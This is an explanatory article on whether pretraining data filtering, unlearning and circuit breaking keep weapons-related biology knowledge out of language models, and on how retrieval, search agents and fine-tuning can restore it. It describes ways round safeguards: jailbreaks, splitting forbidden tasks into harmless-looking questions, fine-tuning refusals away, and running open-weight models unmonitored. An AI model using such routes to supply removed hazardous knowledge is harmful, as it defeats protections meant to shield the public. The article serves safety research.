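# How retrieval and web search can give a filtered AI model back the dangerous knowledge it was trained without

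## Training filters, retrieval and where they meet

Pretraining data filtering removes chosen material from a language model's training text before training begins. Some AI developers use it to keep knowledge about biological and chemical weapons out of their models. Many models now come with a search tool or a connection to a document collection, and either can give the model the removed text when it answers a question.

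As a harmless example, suppose a developer deletes every medical document from a model's training text. The model can then only guess how long a certain drug stays in the blood. If the prompt includes a pharmacology paper that reports the figure, the model answers correctly, even though its weights, the numbers set during training, haven't changed.

In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) measured this effect with nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is all public. They searched that text for the answers to 10,570 questions from SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages, and found no support for about three in ten. Those answers were missing by chance, not because anyone had filtered them out. On those questions, a model with 1.9 billion weights gave the exact answer 1.5% of the time when it saw only the question (closed-book) and 55% of the time when it was also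 given the Wikipedia passage (open-book). A second model judged 69% of the open-book answers correct.

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed knowledge by replacing the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders throughout the training text. The resulting models could recall almost no facts without a source text. But when given the passage for each question, their 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 59.8% of SQuAD questions correctly, compared with 55.9% for a matching model trained on the original text.

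### How a filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented filter for weapons-related biology, which starts with a keyword screen. A language model read 24,453 papers on sensitive biology and listed their characteristic terms. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's plain-language account of the project, also titled *Deep Ignorance*. The screen flags any training document that contains two or more of these terms. The rest, more than nine in ten, go straight into training.

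Keyword matching takes little computation but is imprecise, since plenty of harmless biology uses the same words. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained a classifier, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents. It estimates the probability that each document flagged by the keywords is unsafe, and documents above a set threshold are removed. The classifier used under 1% of the computation needed to train the main model. In their strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase, because they preferred losing harmless text to letting sensitive text through.

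In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an Anthropic study, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every document with a classifier and varied the threshold to trade safety against usefulness. At their chosen setting, accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. That removes a third of the model's margin over chance, a real but modest effect. Building the classifier was also harder than it looked. When they added the version that did best on synthetic test documents as a second step, the trained model's score on the weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling.

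A filter can also remove individual tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) did this with tokens about medicine, because models pick up knowledge from scraps of text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from stray quotations in English pages. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the équivalent figure was about one-thirtieth.

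However, filters can miss some of the text they are meant to remove. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, set out to train a model only on text from before 1931 and used a classifier to catch anachronisms, but the model still learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. How much a filtered model still knows therefore varies, and outsiders can rarely check it. EleutherAI complains that the developers who report safety filtering, including OpenAI for its gpt-oss models, describe neither their methods nor how much they removed. "Filtering for harmful content" can also refer to content unrelated to weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the phrase for a filter that removes sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for later.

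### Why developers filter

The more common safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the refusals) can bring that knowledge out, and so can fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples).

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses certain knowledge or cannot use it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method with two penalties. One pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards that of a novice, and the other limits changes to its activity on ordinary text. One model's accuracy on weapons-related biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to guessing, while its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The method also damaged the model's knowledge of introductory virology,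 which was not a target.

Unlearning's bigger weakness is durability. Rathi and Radford cite several later studies in which a few steps of hostile fine-tuning undid current unlearning methods. Filtering holds up better, presumably because less of the knowledge is left in the weights to restore. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted up to 10,000 steps. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), again using medicine as the test subject, filtered the training text and also trained the model against the unwanted knowledge as it learned. An attacker then needed more than twenty times as much medical text to restore that knowledge as after filtering alone.

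Durable safeguards matter most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, modify and run outside the developer's control. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor and block inputs and outputs. If it releases them, users can fine-tune the refusals away, and the company cannot recall the copies. A model's lack of dangerous knowledge is one of the few safeguards that are still present in a downloaded copy.

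### Stored knowledge, context and retrieval

All three methods were designed with stored knowledge in mind, meaning what a model can recall from its weights without consulting a document. A training filter does not control the context, which is the text the model is given when it answers, including the question, any instructions and any retrieved documents.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automatically fetches documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's context for it to use in answering. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020).

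1. Index. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. An encoder, itself a small neural network, turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its content.
2. Query. Another encoder turned the user's question into a vector of the same kind.
3. Ranking. The system scored each chunk $z$ against the question $x$ by the inner product of their vectors, so that $p(z \mid x) \propto \exp(\mathbf{d}(z)^\top \mathbf{q}(x))$, and kept the few chunks with the highest scores.
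4. Insertion. It joined the text of each retained chunk to the question.
5. Answer. The language model wrote its answer from the combined text, and chunks with higher scores counted for more.

Lewis and colleagues emphasized that replacing the index updates the system's knowledge without retraining. This is the main problem for a developer who has spent money keeping a subject out of the weights, because a new index can supply that subject again.

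Stored knowledge still helps when a model can use retrieval. With the right passage supplied, Gu and colleagues' model gave the exact answer to 67% of questions whose answers were in its training text and 55% of questions whose answers were not. Irrelevant documents also reduce accuracy. On another set of questions, accuracy dropped from 49% with the answer passage alone to 38% when four distracting passages were placed between the answer passage and the question. A passage can also supply a fact more easily than a skill. Levine and colleagues showed their pre-1931 models sample programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. The models managed only one-line programs and small changes to the samples.

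A search agent is a model that, instead of relying on a single lookup, writes its own search queries, reads the results and searches again before answering. *DeepDiver* (2025) formalizes this loop. At round $t$, the model has a history $\mathcal{H}_{t-1}$ containing the question and all earlier reasoning, queries and retrieved documents. It writes new reasoning $r_t$, then either issues more queries $s_t$ and adds the resulting documents $d_t$ to the history, or stops and answers. *SiriusHelper* (2026) describes agents that draw on both web pages and private databases in the same search.

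A filtered model probably gains more from searching repeatedly than from a single lookup. A model trained without a field's vocabulary will write a poor first query, but the first results contain the vocabulary, and the model can use it in the second query. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) draws a similar contrast between ordinary RAG, which cannot refine its query, and an agent, which plans and adapts over many turns.

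Each step of retrieval is also a place where somebody could intervene. Who that is depends on the deployment.

| Step | Private document store | Hosted web search | Self-run open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | The organisation that owns the store picks every document | A search company indexes the open web; the AI developer can exclude sites | Whoever runs the model picks the documents or the search service |
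| Query | The user or the model writes it; the store's owner can log it | The model writes it; the developer can inspect or block it | The model writes it; only the person running it and any outside search service see it |
| Ranking | The owner's software | The search company, sometimes with re-ranking by the developer | The runner's own software or an outside search service |
| Insertion | The owner's software can screen documents first | The developer can screen pages first | The runner decides |
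| Answer | The owner, and the developer if it hosts the model, can monitor it | The developer can monitor and block it | Nobody but the runner |

The last column does not list the developer of a self-run model. An outside search service may still refuse a query or leave a page out of its results, but it may not know that the query comes from a language model, let alone which one.

### Proxy knowledge and WMDP-Bio

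Publishing a test of real weapons knowledge would reveal that knowledge, so researchers use a proxy, which is harmless expert knowledge close to the dangerous kind. Rathi and Radford use medicine. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) uses Spanish and Wikipedia's biology articles, partly because its models are too small to score meaningfully on anything closer to weapons.

The standard proxy for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li and colleagues released in 2024. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 four-choice questions on six topics, ranging from the history of biological weapons to laboratory methods in virology and gene therapy. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, whose content Li and colleagues describe as a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of hazardous knowledge. Experts withheld 122 biology questions that they judged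 too sensitive to release. Two models scored about the same on that private set as on the public one, both before and after unlearning, so WMDP-Bio seems to track knowledge more sensitive than its public questions contain.

The benchmark still doesn't measure the ability to cause harm. Li and colleagues claim only that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help, since a high-scoring model may be unable to put the facts together into a working sequence of steps. High scores are now common, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists four openly released models that score between 78% and 86%.

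Part of any such score comes from test-taking strategy. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, nearly twice what random guessing would. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, leaving a subset of 868. They also made a version that doesn't list the choices and instead measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

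The format also leaves out most of what laboratory work requires. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds troubleshooting tests, in which a model must work out what went wrong in a real experiment. The answers depend on hands-on details that written protocols tend to omit. A model could score 86% on WMDP-Bio and still be of little use in a laboratory. For retrieval research, the benchmark only needs to show whether a model has a certain body of facts and whether supplying a document restores them, and it does this reasonably well.

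### Can it, and will it?

The evidence on retrieval covers both whether the model is able to use retrieved knowledge and whether it is willing to. Writers on the subject often treat these as one question.

Open-book tests measure a model's ability. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the source text was in the context. They had not trained any of these models to act as assistants, so the result is only about ability. Counting how often a finished assistant refuses harmful requests, with and without a search tool, measures its willingness to help but gives little evidence of what it could have done.

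A low score can reflect refusals as well as missing knowledge. In the Code World Model tests, one of the four models refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions. Those shares are too small to matter, but a more cautious model could score low even if it had the knowledge to answer every question. Li and colleagues had the same concern about their unlearned models, so they trained simple probes on the models' internal activity to look for knowledge that didn't show in the answers. The probes did only slightly better than chance.

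Filtering limits what a model can do, but its effect on what the model is willing to do is unsettled. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests. Rathi and Radford found that refusal training on medical questions worked better on their filtered models than on an unfiltered one. But *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) found that models refused more precisely when they retained more knowledge of a hazardous field. If that holds for weapons knowledge, a filtered model with a search tool could be worse than an unfiltered one at recognising which retrieved pages call for a refusal.

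How much a model's willingness to help and its ability to help each matter depends on who holds the weights. On a hosted service, the developer can train, monitor and correct the model's willingness. Anyone able to fine-tune an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so it is safer to judge the risk by what the model can do when given a document.

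## The argument that removing knowledge from the weights is not enough

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argued in *UnUnlearning* that removing knowledge from a model cannot by itself stop the model from using that knowledge. The nine authors, all at Google DeepMind, ran no experiments. Their argument is about unlearning, but it applies almost unchanged to pretraining data filtering.

They define knowledge broadly, as any information available to the model, whether in its weights, in the prompt or in a source it can search. They distinguish two purposes of unlearning. Unlearning for privacy removes particular training records, and it is exact if the result is indistinguishable from a model retrained without them. Unlearning for content regulation tries to stop a model from producing forbidden material, regardless of which documents it learned from. They use "content filtering" to mean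 screening a model's inputs and outputs, not filtering its training text. They use "ununlearning" to mean supplying knowledge through the context that the model had removed or never learned.

They illustrate this with animals. A model holds six basic concepts, or "axioms": ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. It builds "theorems" from them. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Suppose the developer perfectly removes the forbidden concept "tiger". The model still has "cat", and it keeps "big" and "striped" because it needs them for zebras. A user can then restore the missing concept in one sentence by telling the model that a tiger is a big, striped cat.

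The argument has four steps.

1. A model that never trained on the forbidden material is the best result any unlearning method could achieve.
2. That model still has the basic knowledge from which the forbidden material is built, because permitted tasks depend on it.
3. Language models can use knowledge that they meet for the first time in the context.
4. Anyone who puts the missing piece in the context can therefore restore the behaviour, so the developer must keep screening inputs and outputs for as long as the model is in use.

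With the right prompt, the unlearned model behaves much as the original did on the forbidden material. In symbols, $M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$, where $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ is the unlearned one and $\hat{X}$ is the forbidden material.

Shumailov and colleagues don't expect screening to be fully reliable either. Whether a question is harmful often depends on its context, and an attacker can split a forbidden task into questions that each look harmless. An attacker can even learn from a refusal which ideas are worth pursuing. The researchers also consider teaching the model that some subjects are off limits, but the developer would have to foresee every harmful use.

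### Testing the steps

In one respect, unlearning can remove knowledge more thoroughly than never training on it, because it can also make a model worse at using that knowledge when the prompt supplies it. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, trained two small models on profiles of invented authors and removed some of the profiles with six unlearning methods. They then asked the models about the removed authors, with the answer included in the prompt. On the smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT, scores were between 15.5% and 100% lower than before unlearning. The method that Li and colleagues proposed alongside the WMDP benchmark was among the most destructive. In one example, the model produced a string of meaningless syllables.

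So imperfect unlearning can, at least partly, prevent a model from using the removed knowledge when it appears in the prompt, while perfect removal would not. Peng and colleagues consider this a defect because they have in mind copyrighted or personal text that a user may legitimately supply. They fixed it by adding a training term that keeps the model's answers close to the original model's whenever the fact is in the prompt. A developer worried about weapons might prefer to leave it unfixed, though fine-tuning can undo unlearning. Filtering doesn't impair the model's use of facts in the prompt, so the argument applies more fully to a filtered model than to many unlearned ones.

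Some evidence supports the claim that the building blocks remain. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, a 2026 benchmark, reports that unlearned facts can often be recovered without giving the model any new information, and that questions linking several facts often recover more than direct questions do. It attributes this to the surrounding network of related knowledge, which survives unlearning. However, unlearning often hides a fact without erasing it, so some of these recoveries may have exposed a hidden copy that a filtered model would not have.

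The tiger is also a convenient example because the model needs only a definition. A model can't work out how long a drug stays in the blood from the other things it knows, because somebody had to measure it. In the paper's terms, a filter removes many axioms as well as theorems. A user can type a missing axiom into the prompt only if they already know it, in which case the model adds less.

With search, the user no longer needs to have the missing knowledge, or even know that it exists, as long as someone has published it and the model can find it. The strength of the argument in practice therefore depends on how well search can replace what the filter removed.

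### What search has to supply

Facts are the easiest kind of knowledge to restore through retrieval. For *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two matching collections of more than 6,000 documents each. One used real names, and the other replaced them with invented ones (Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, and Toronto became Metrovale). Without documents, models scored about 20 out of 100 on questions about the real world and close to zero on questions about the invented one. When the researchers supplied the necessary documents mixed with some irrelevant ones, the models did at least as well on the invented world as on the real one, because they had no prior knowledge of the invented world to interfere with using the documents.

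The gap between the real and unfamiliar worlds returned when the models had to retrieve the documents. A single lookup raised scores in both worlds but helped more in the real one, and the gap grew by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini. When the same model alternated between reasoning and retrieving, the gap was 5.2 points smaller than without documents. Gu, Bhat and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to poorer retrieval in the unfamiliar world. But their retrieval system relied on a language model, so some of the difficulty may not arise with an ordinary search engine.

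A filtered model might also lack the vocabulary to write good queries. *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (Abe, Takeoka and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models add text to search queries, comparing questions the models could answer with questions they couldn't. In one test on general web questions, Llama 3 8B wrote a mock answer as extra search text. With keyword search, this raised a 100-point ranking score by 4.0 points when the model knew the answer and lowered it by 1.1 when it didn't. Rewording the question instead did less harm, probably because it takes less knowledge.

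For biomedical questions, the extra text slightly improved the ranking in keyword search, whether or not the model knew the answer. In search systems that compare vectors, it made the ranking worse, considerably more so when the model didn't know the answer. A model can avoid this problem by searching with the user's own words. Keyword searches with the original biomedical question ranked relevant papers higher for questions the model couldn't answer than for those it could.

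Neither experiment used a filtered model. *SynthWorlds* changed the names of things but kept the concepts the same, while a model that had never read any virology would lack both the names and the concepts. Such a model could have more trouble searching than the models tested in *SynthWorlds*, at least on the first query.

Procedures are harder for models to use than facts, even when the whole procedure is in the context. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 1,899 tasks around material that models were unlikely to have seen in training, such as the laws of a fictional country. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, GPT-5.1, the best of ten models, solved 23.7% of all tasks and 23.8% of those that required following a procedure, but 18.1% of those that mostly involved working out patterns from data or simulations.

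In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had to plan a delivery using the manual for an invented fleet of drones. It correctly refused to use a command that wasn't in the manual, but its plan left out a compulsory airspace request and never specified the drone or the destination. Omissions like these would ruin a real procedure. Tasks had an average of 16.6 requirements, and a model got no credit unless it met all of them. The ten models also date from 2025, so the results probably understate what current models can do with a good set of instructions.

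Search results can also be wrong, and a filtered model has little knowledge of the filtered subject to check them against. *DeepStress* (2026) includes a test in which every relevant document a search agent finds is false. On HotpotQA, an older set of questions about well-known facts, the agents still answered some questions correctly from stored knowledge. On BrowseComp-Plus, where stored knowledge is of little use, they scored almost zero. A filtered model is in much the same position on a filtered subject. It could still compare several sources and favour the claims they agree on, if enough of those sources are accurate.

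It is also uncertain how much judgement an unfiltered model has. In a side test, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of rival scientific explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence. The model chose correctly 87% of the time when it could see the names involved and 48% when they were disguised, where guessing would give 50%. The test covered only five cases, but it suggests that a model can appear to use scientific judgement when it is relying on memory. If so, filtering would remove some of that apparent judgement along with the facts.

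Neither search nor training text can supply hands-on skill that nobody has written down, so filtering makes no difference there. Filtering matters more for practical advice that people have written down only in passing, such as a remark in a paper or a reply on a forum. An unfiltered model may have absorbed a good deal of this advice, whereas a filtered model would have to find each piece.

### Five facts, on five pages or one

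To illustrate how much this scattering could matter, suppose that a task requires five facts, with invented probabilities for each. A fact has a 0.8 chance of being available online. If it is, the model has a 0.7 chance of finding it, and once it has found the fact, a 0.9 chance of using it correctly. Search therefore supplies a given fact with probability $s = 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.504$. The chance that a model already knows the fact, $k$, is 0.05 if the model is filtered and 0.6 if it isn't.

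A model has a fact if it knows it or, failing that, if search supplies it. If it must find each fact separately, and the searches are independent of one another,

$$P(\text{all five}) = \bigl(k + (1-k)s\bigr)^5.$$

The expression in brackets is 0.529 for the filtered model and 0.802 for the unfiltered one. Raising these to the fifth power gives about 4% and 33%.

If one page holds all five facts, a single successful search is enough. A model that misses the page can still succeed if it already knows all five, so the probability of success is $s + (1-s)k^5$. This is about 50% for the filtered model and 54% for the unfiltered one.

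| Invented scenario | Filtered model has all five | Unfiltered model has all five |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.00003% | 8% |
| Five separate searches | 4% | 33% |
| One page with all five facts | 50% | 54% |
| Five separate searches that tend to succeed or fail together | 30% | 46% |
| Five separate searches, with the filtered model finding available facts half the time | 1% | 33% |

Filtering helps most where knowledge is scattered. When finding the knowledge takes five separate searches, the unfiltered model is eight times as likely to succeed as the filtered one, but when a single page contains it all, the unfiltered model has hardly any advantage. A filter can therefore become less useful after the model's release if someone publishes a good summary.

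The independence assumption makes the filter look more effective than it is. A subject with one well-indexed paper usually has several, and a paper that contains one of the facts may cite the sources of the others. For the fourth row of the table, suppose that search supplies each fact with probability 0.9 in half of all subjects and 0.108 in the other half. The average is still 0.504, but the chance of having all five facts becomes 30% for the filtered model and 46% for the unfiltered one. The unfiltered model's advantage falls from eightfold to about 1.5-fold.

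Widely repeated facts are likely to be both in an unfiltered model's weights and near the top of search results, so if a filter removes them from the training data, the user may need only one more search to find them. Obscure facts may be unavailable to both the filtered and the unfiltered model.

Other simplifications make the filter look less effective than it is. The main calculation assumes both models search equally well. If the filtered model found an available fact only half the time, its chance of having all five would drop to about 1%, as in the last row. The calculation also assumes the model knows which five facts it needs. A model that has never read about a field may not realise that something is missing, unless it finds a page that sets out the whole task.

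### Learning from a few retrieved examples

These calculations treat knowledge as a list of facts, but a very capable model might need much less than the full list. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, but they suggest that this trend could eventually reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few documents that the filter missed, or from a few examples that a search tool put in its context.

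The clearest evidence on learning an unfamiliar field from examples comes from the Python test that Levine and colleagues gave their pre-1931 models. In one of the more impressive successes, a model wrote a function to decode a simple cipher by copying the encoding function and changing a plus sign to a minus. The models did far worse than matching ones trained on modern web text, but they improved slowly and steadily with more training compute. This is consistent with the conjecture, but the largest model had only 13 billion parameters, so the results give little idea of how quickly a frontier model would learn.

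Rathi and Radford reply that filtering would still be useful. A model that has to work out a subject from a few examples must reason at length before it answers. A classifier monitoring that reasoning has much more to inspect than a single, possibly disguised question, so a jailbreak should be harder to hide.

This is a good reply for a hosted service where the developer can read the model's reasoning. It doesn't apply when somebody runs an open-weight model privately, because nobody is monitoring it. It is also weaker if search finds a complete answer, because copying five facts from a page leaves little reasoning to monitor. One could also object that monitoring good enough to catch such a model would make filtering redundant.

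### Working out the missing knowledge

A capable model might not need search to recover the removed knowledge. People worked out today's dangerous technologies from more basic science and experiment, so a model that understands the basic science could in principle work them out again. A developer could prevent this only by removing the basic science too, which would leave the model of little use to biologists and chemists.

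Some of this inference could happen during training. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes a model fine-tuned only on the distances between an unnamed city and other, known cities. The model could then name the city as Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any reasoning. A filter that removed every explicit statement of a fact could miss such hints. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a related ability in GPT-4o but no sign of it in the smaller GPT-4o mini, so the ability may increase with model capability.

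The Paris model, however, only had to match the distances to a city it had already learned about. A filtered model would often have to infer something that was not in its training data. Another experiment in *Connecting the Dots* is closer to that situation. Models trained only on input-output pairs could state a definition of the mathematical function that connected them.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested rediscovery more directly. They took 20 classic algorithms, including Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, and used unlearning to suppress each one in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The models had to solve programming problems that required a method as efficient as the suppressed one. They could run code and received feedback after each failed attempt.

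Even with 128 attempts at each algorithm, the three models between them recovered only 11 of the 20. All 11 were among the 12 with lower difficulty ratings, and no model recovered any of the six with the highest. Even these results probably overstate the models' inventiveness, because unlearning may have left traces of the algorithms behind.

A step-by-step description in plain language raised the average success rate of the two reasoning models from 30% and 35% to about 73%, and with it each model solved every problem type at least once. A search might return a similar description. For models of this size, retrieval therefore looks like a far easier way to regain missing knowledge than rediscovery, and a retrieved outline can be enough even if the model has to fill in the details.

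Much larger models would surely recover more of the algorithms. But algorithms are unusually easy to rediscover, since they follow from logic and a computer can check an attempt in seconds. In biology, many of the missing facts are measurements that can't be derived by reasoning, and testing a guess requires a laboratory.

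## Open-book tests of models trained on filtered data

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether a filtered model can use a document on the subject missing from its training. They trained several language models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the others on text with weapons-related biology removed. They asked the models the same questions with and without the source text.

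### Models that differ only in their training text

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million web documents. The last 50 billion, called the annealing phase, came from more carefully chosen text. Half of that was more web pages, and most of the rest was research papers, Wikipedia articles and instructions paired with answers. O'Brien and colleagues used more science than usual in this phase because filtering would have made little difference if the unfiltered model had not learned some of the proxy knowledge. They trained only until the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio and spent the rest of their computing budget on filtering experiments. A computing contract worth $476,000 covered all the pretraining runs.

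The strong filter, which used the keyword screen alone, removed 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the annealing documents. The weak filter used the same screen in the main phase, but in the annealing phase it removed a flagged document only if the classifier also scored it as unsafe, so it removed only 5.0% of the documents there. The two filters therefore treated ten-elevenths of the training text identically. The filtered models trained twice on a little of their text to keep the totals equal. All other settings were identical, so any large difference in scores should come from the missing text.

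On a labelled test set that included ordinary web pages, the keyword screen caught 98% of the unsafe documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unsafe.

### Circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a chosen subject. In this case, the training added small sets of extra weights to six of the model's 32 layers and used two collections of text, one harmless and one on the chosen subject.

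Let $h(x)$ be the activation vector, the list of numbers that a layer produces for a text $x$, before this training, and let $h'(x)$ be the same layer's vector afterwards. The training has two aims:

$$h'(x) \approx h(x) \ \text{ for harmless text,} \qquad h'(x) \cdot h(x) \approx 0 \ \text{ for text on the target subject.}$$

An inner product of zero means the new vector is at right angles to the old one. Later layers learned to use information along the old direction, and that information is no longer there. Almost nothing changes on harmless text, so the model should work normally on it.

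A second version adds latent adversarial training. During training, an algorithm alters the model's internal activations to bring out the suppressed answers, and the model learns not to give them despite these changes.

### Scores without a document

EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that released the models, lists the models' closed-book scores. The first column below shows scores on the 868-question subset of WMDP-Bio, and the second shows scores on the version that hides the answer choices. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge. Random guessing would score 25% on all three tests.

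| Model | WMDP-Bio, choices shown | WMDP-Bio, choices hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Circuit breaking only | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| Circuit breaking with adversarial training only | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% |
| Weak filter and circuit breaking | 25.5% | 26.8% | 41.5% |
| Strong filter and circuit breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% | 39.5% |
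| Strong filter and circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.8% | 24.0% | 42.1% |

Raw scores make the filters look weaker than they are, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right. Chen and colleagues correct for this in their own experiment by comparing margins over chance:

$$\text{share of the margin kept} = \frac{\text{filtered score} - 25}{\text{unfiltered score} - 25}.$$

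By this measure, the weak filter left 50% of the unfiltered model's margin when the model could see the choices but only 16% when it couldn't. The strong filter left 58% with the choices visible and none with them hidden. The hidden-choice figures probably measure knowledge better, since a model that sees four answers can sometimes rule out the implausible ones. Differences of a point or two between the filters mean little, because with 868 questions the standard error of each score is about 1.6 points.

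A much lighter filter, which removed only 0.9% of the web documents and 2.0% of the annealing documents, still achieved 55% of the weak filter's reduction with the answer choices shown and 73% with them hidden. Much of the proxy knowledge therefore seems to come from the small share of documents that the classifier rates as clearly unsafe.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models had scored badly because the filter had also removed practice with exam questions. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any with too many of the listed biology terms. Both models gained about two points and the gap between them stayed at almost ten, so the filtered model's low score was not due to unfamiliarity with the format.

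O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models false biology. They had Claude, Anthropic's model, rewrite the sensitive papers with errors, and mixed these versions into the annealing phase. The false papers often raised the models' scores on the proxy questions. The researchers suspect that text resembling real biology helped the models guess, and that isolated errors didn't form a coherent false belief.

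### Resistance to fine-tuning

Circuit breaking looks at least as good as filtering when judged by closed-book scores, but its weakness appears when someone trains the model further. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the expert-selected biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors.

Every model's proxy score rose. The circuit-broken models returned to about the unfiltered model's level after a small part of the training, while the filtered models were still below it at the end. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles with no particular focus on biology also undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. A company that fine-tuned a circuit-broken model for harmless purposes could therefore remove the safeguard by accident, whereas a filtered model has no hidden knowledge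 for such training to expose.

The 10,000 steps are more than earlier studies had tried on models of this kind, but O'Brien and colleagues do not consider that many in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little cost. The researchers expect good training text to be harder to obtain. Creating the WMDP questions and document collections cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect than a proxy for it.

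The version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 adds a test of an attack that uses the text the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on the 80,000 removed annealing documents that the classifier had rated most dangerous. For the same number of tokens, these documents raised scores less than the expert-selected papers did, especially when the answer choices were hidden. The difference would probably shrink if an attacker had everything the filter had removed.

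### The same questions with the abstract supplied

Fine-tuning takes thousands of documents to put the missing knowledge back into the weights, while retrieval needs only one good document for each question. To measure the effect of retrieval, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the same collection of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions with one correct answer, which an expert should know without the abstract. A non-expert should find each question hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Every model answered the questions both without the abstract (closed-book) and with it in the context (open-book).

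The paper shows the results in a bar chart without printed values, so comparisons can only be approximate. In the closed-book test, the filtered model did little better than guessing. O'Brien and colleagues report in their plain-language account that it did much better with the abstract, nearly matching the unfiltered model. They suggest that the best answers draw on both the passage and what a model already knows. The *NanoKnow* result fits this explanation: when given a passage, the model tested there also did somewhat better if the answer had been in its training text.

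Filtered models with circuit breaking still answered badly when given the abstract. But none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with open-book access.

The ICLR version reports the same result. It drops two footnotes from the original, one saying that a person could use the search tool without the model and the other proposing databases of sensitive knowledge for trusted users.

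### Why circuit breaking blocks the passage

A filter changes which facts a model learns but hardly affects its ability to read. Models learn to find stated facts in a passage by training on text about every subject, and more than nine-tenths of the training documents remained after filtering. The annealing phase also included millions of instructions with answers. The filtered model can therefore read a biology abstract in its context much as it reads one about geology.

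Circuit breaking responds to a text's subject, regardless of its source. To answer from an abstract, the model must turn the abstract's words into internal activity that later layers can use. If those words resemble the texts used in circuit-breaking training, the extra weights push that activity away from its usual direction, and the model loses the answer along with the rest of the passage. Peng and colleagues found a similar effect in their unlearned models, which often couldn't use a removed fact even when the prompt stated it.

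A circuit-broken model would presumably also be unable to help a vaccine researcher with a paper that covers the blocked material. Circuit breaking can reduce general ability too. In EleutherAI's figures, adding plain circuit breaking to the strong filter lowered MMLU from 43.2% to 39.5% and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 55.9% to 48.0%. The adversarially trained version avoided most of this loss, scoring 42.1% and 56.2%.

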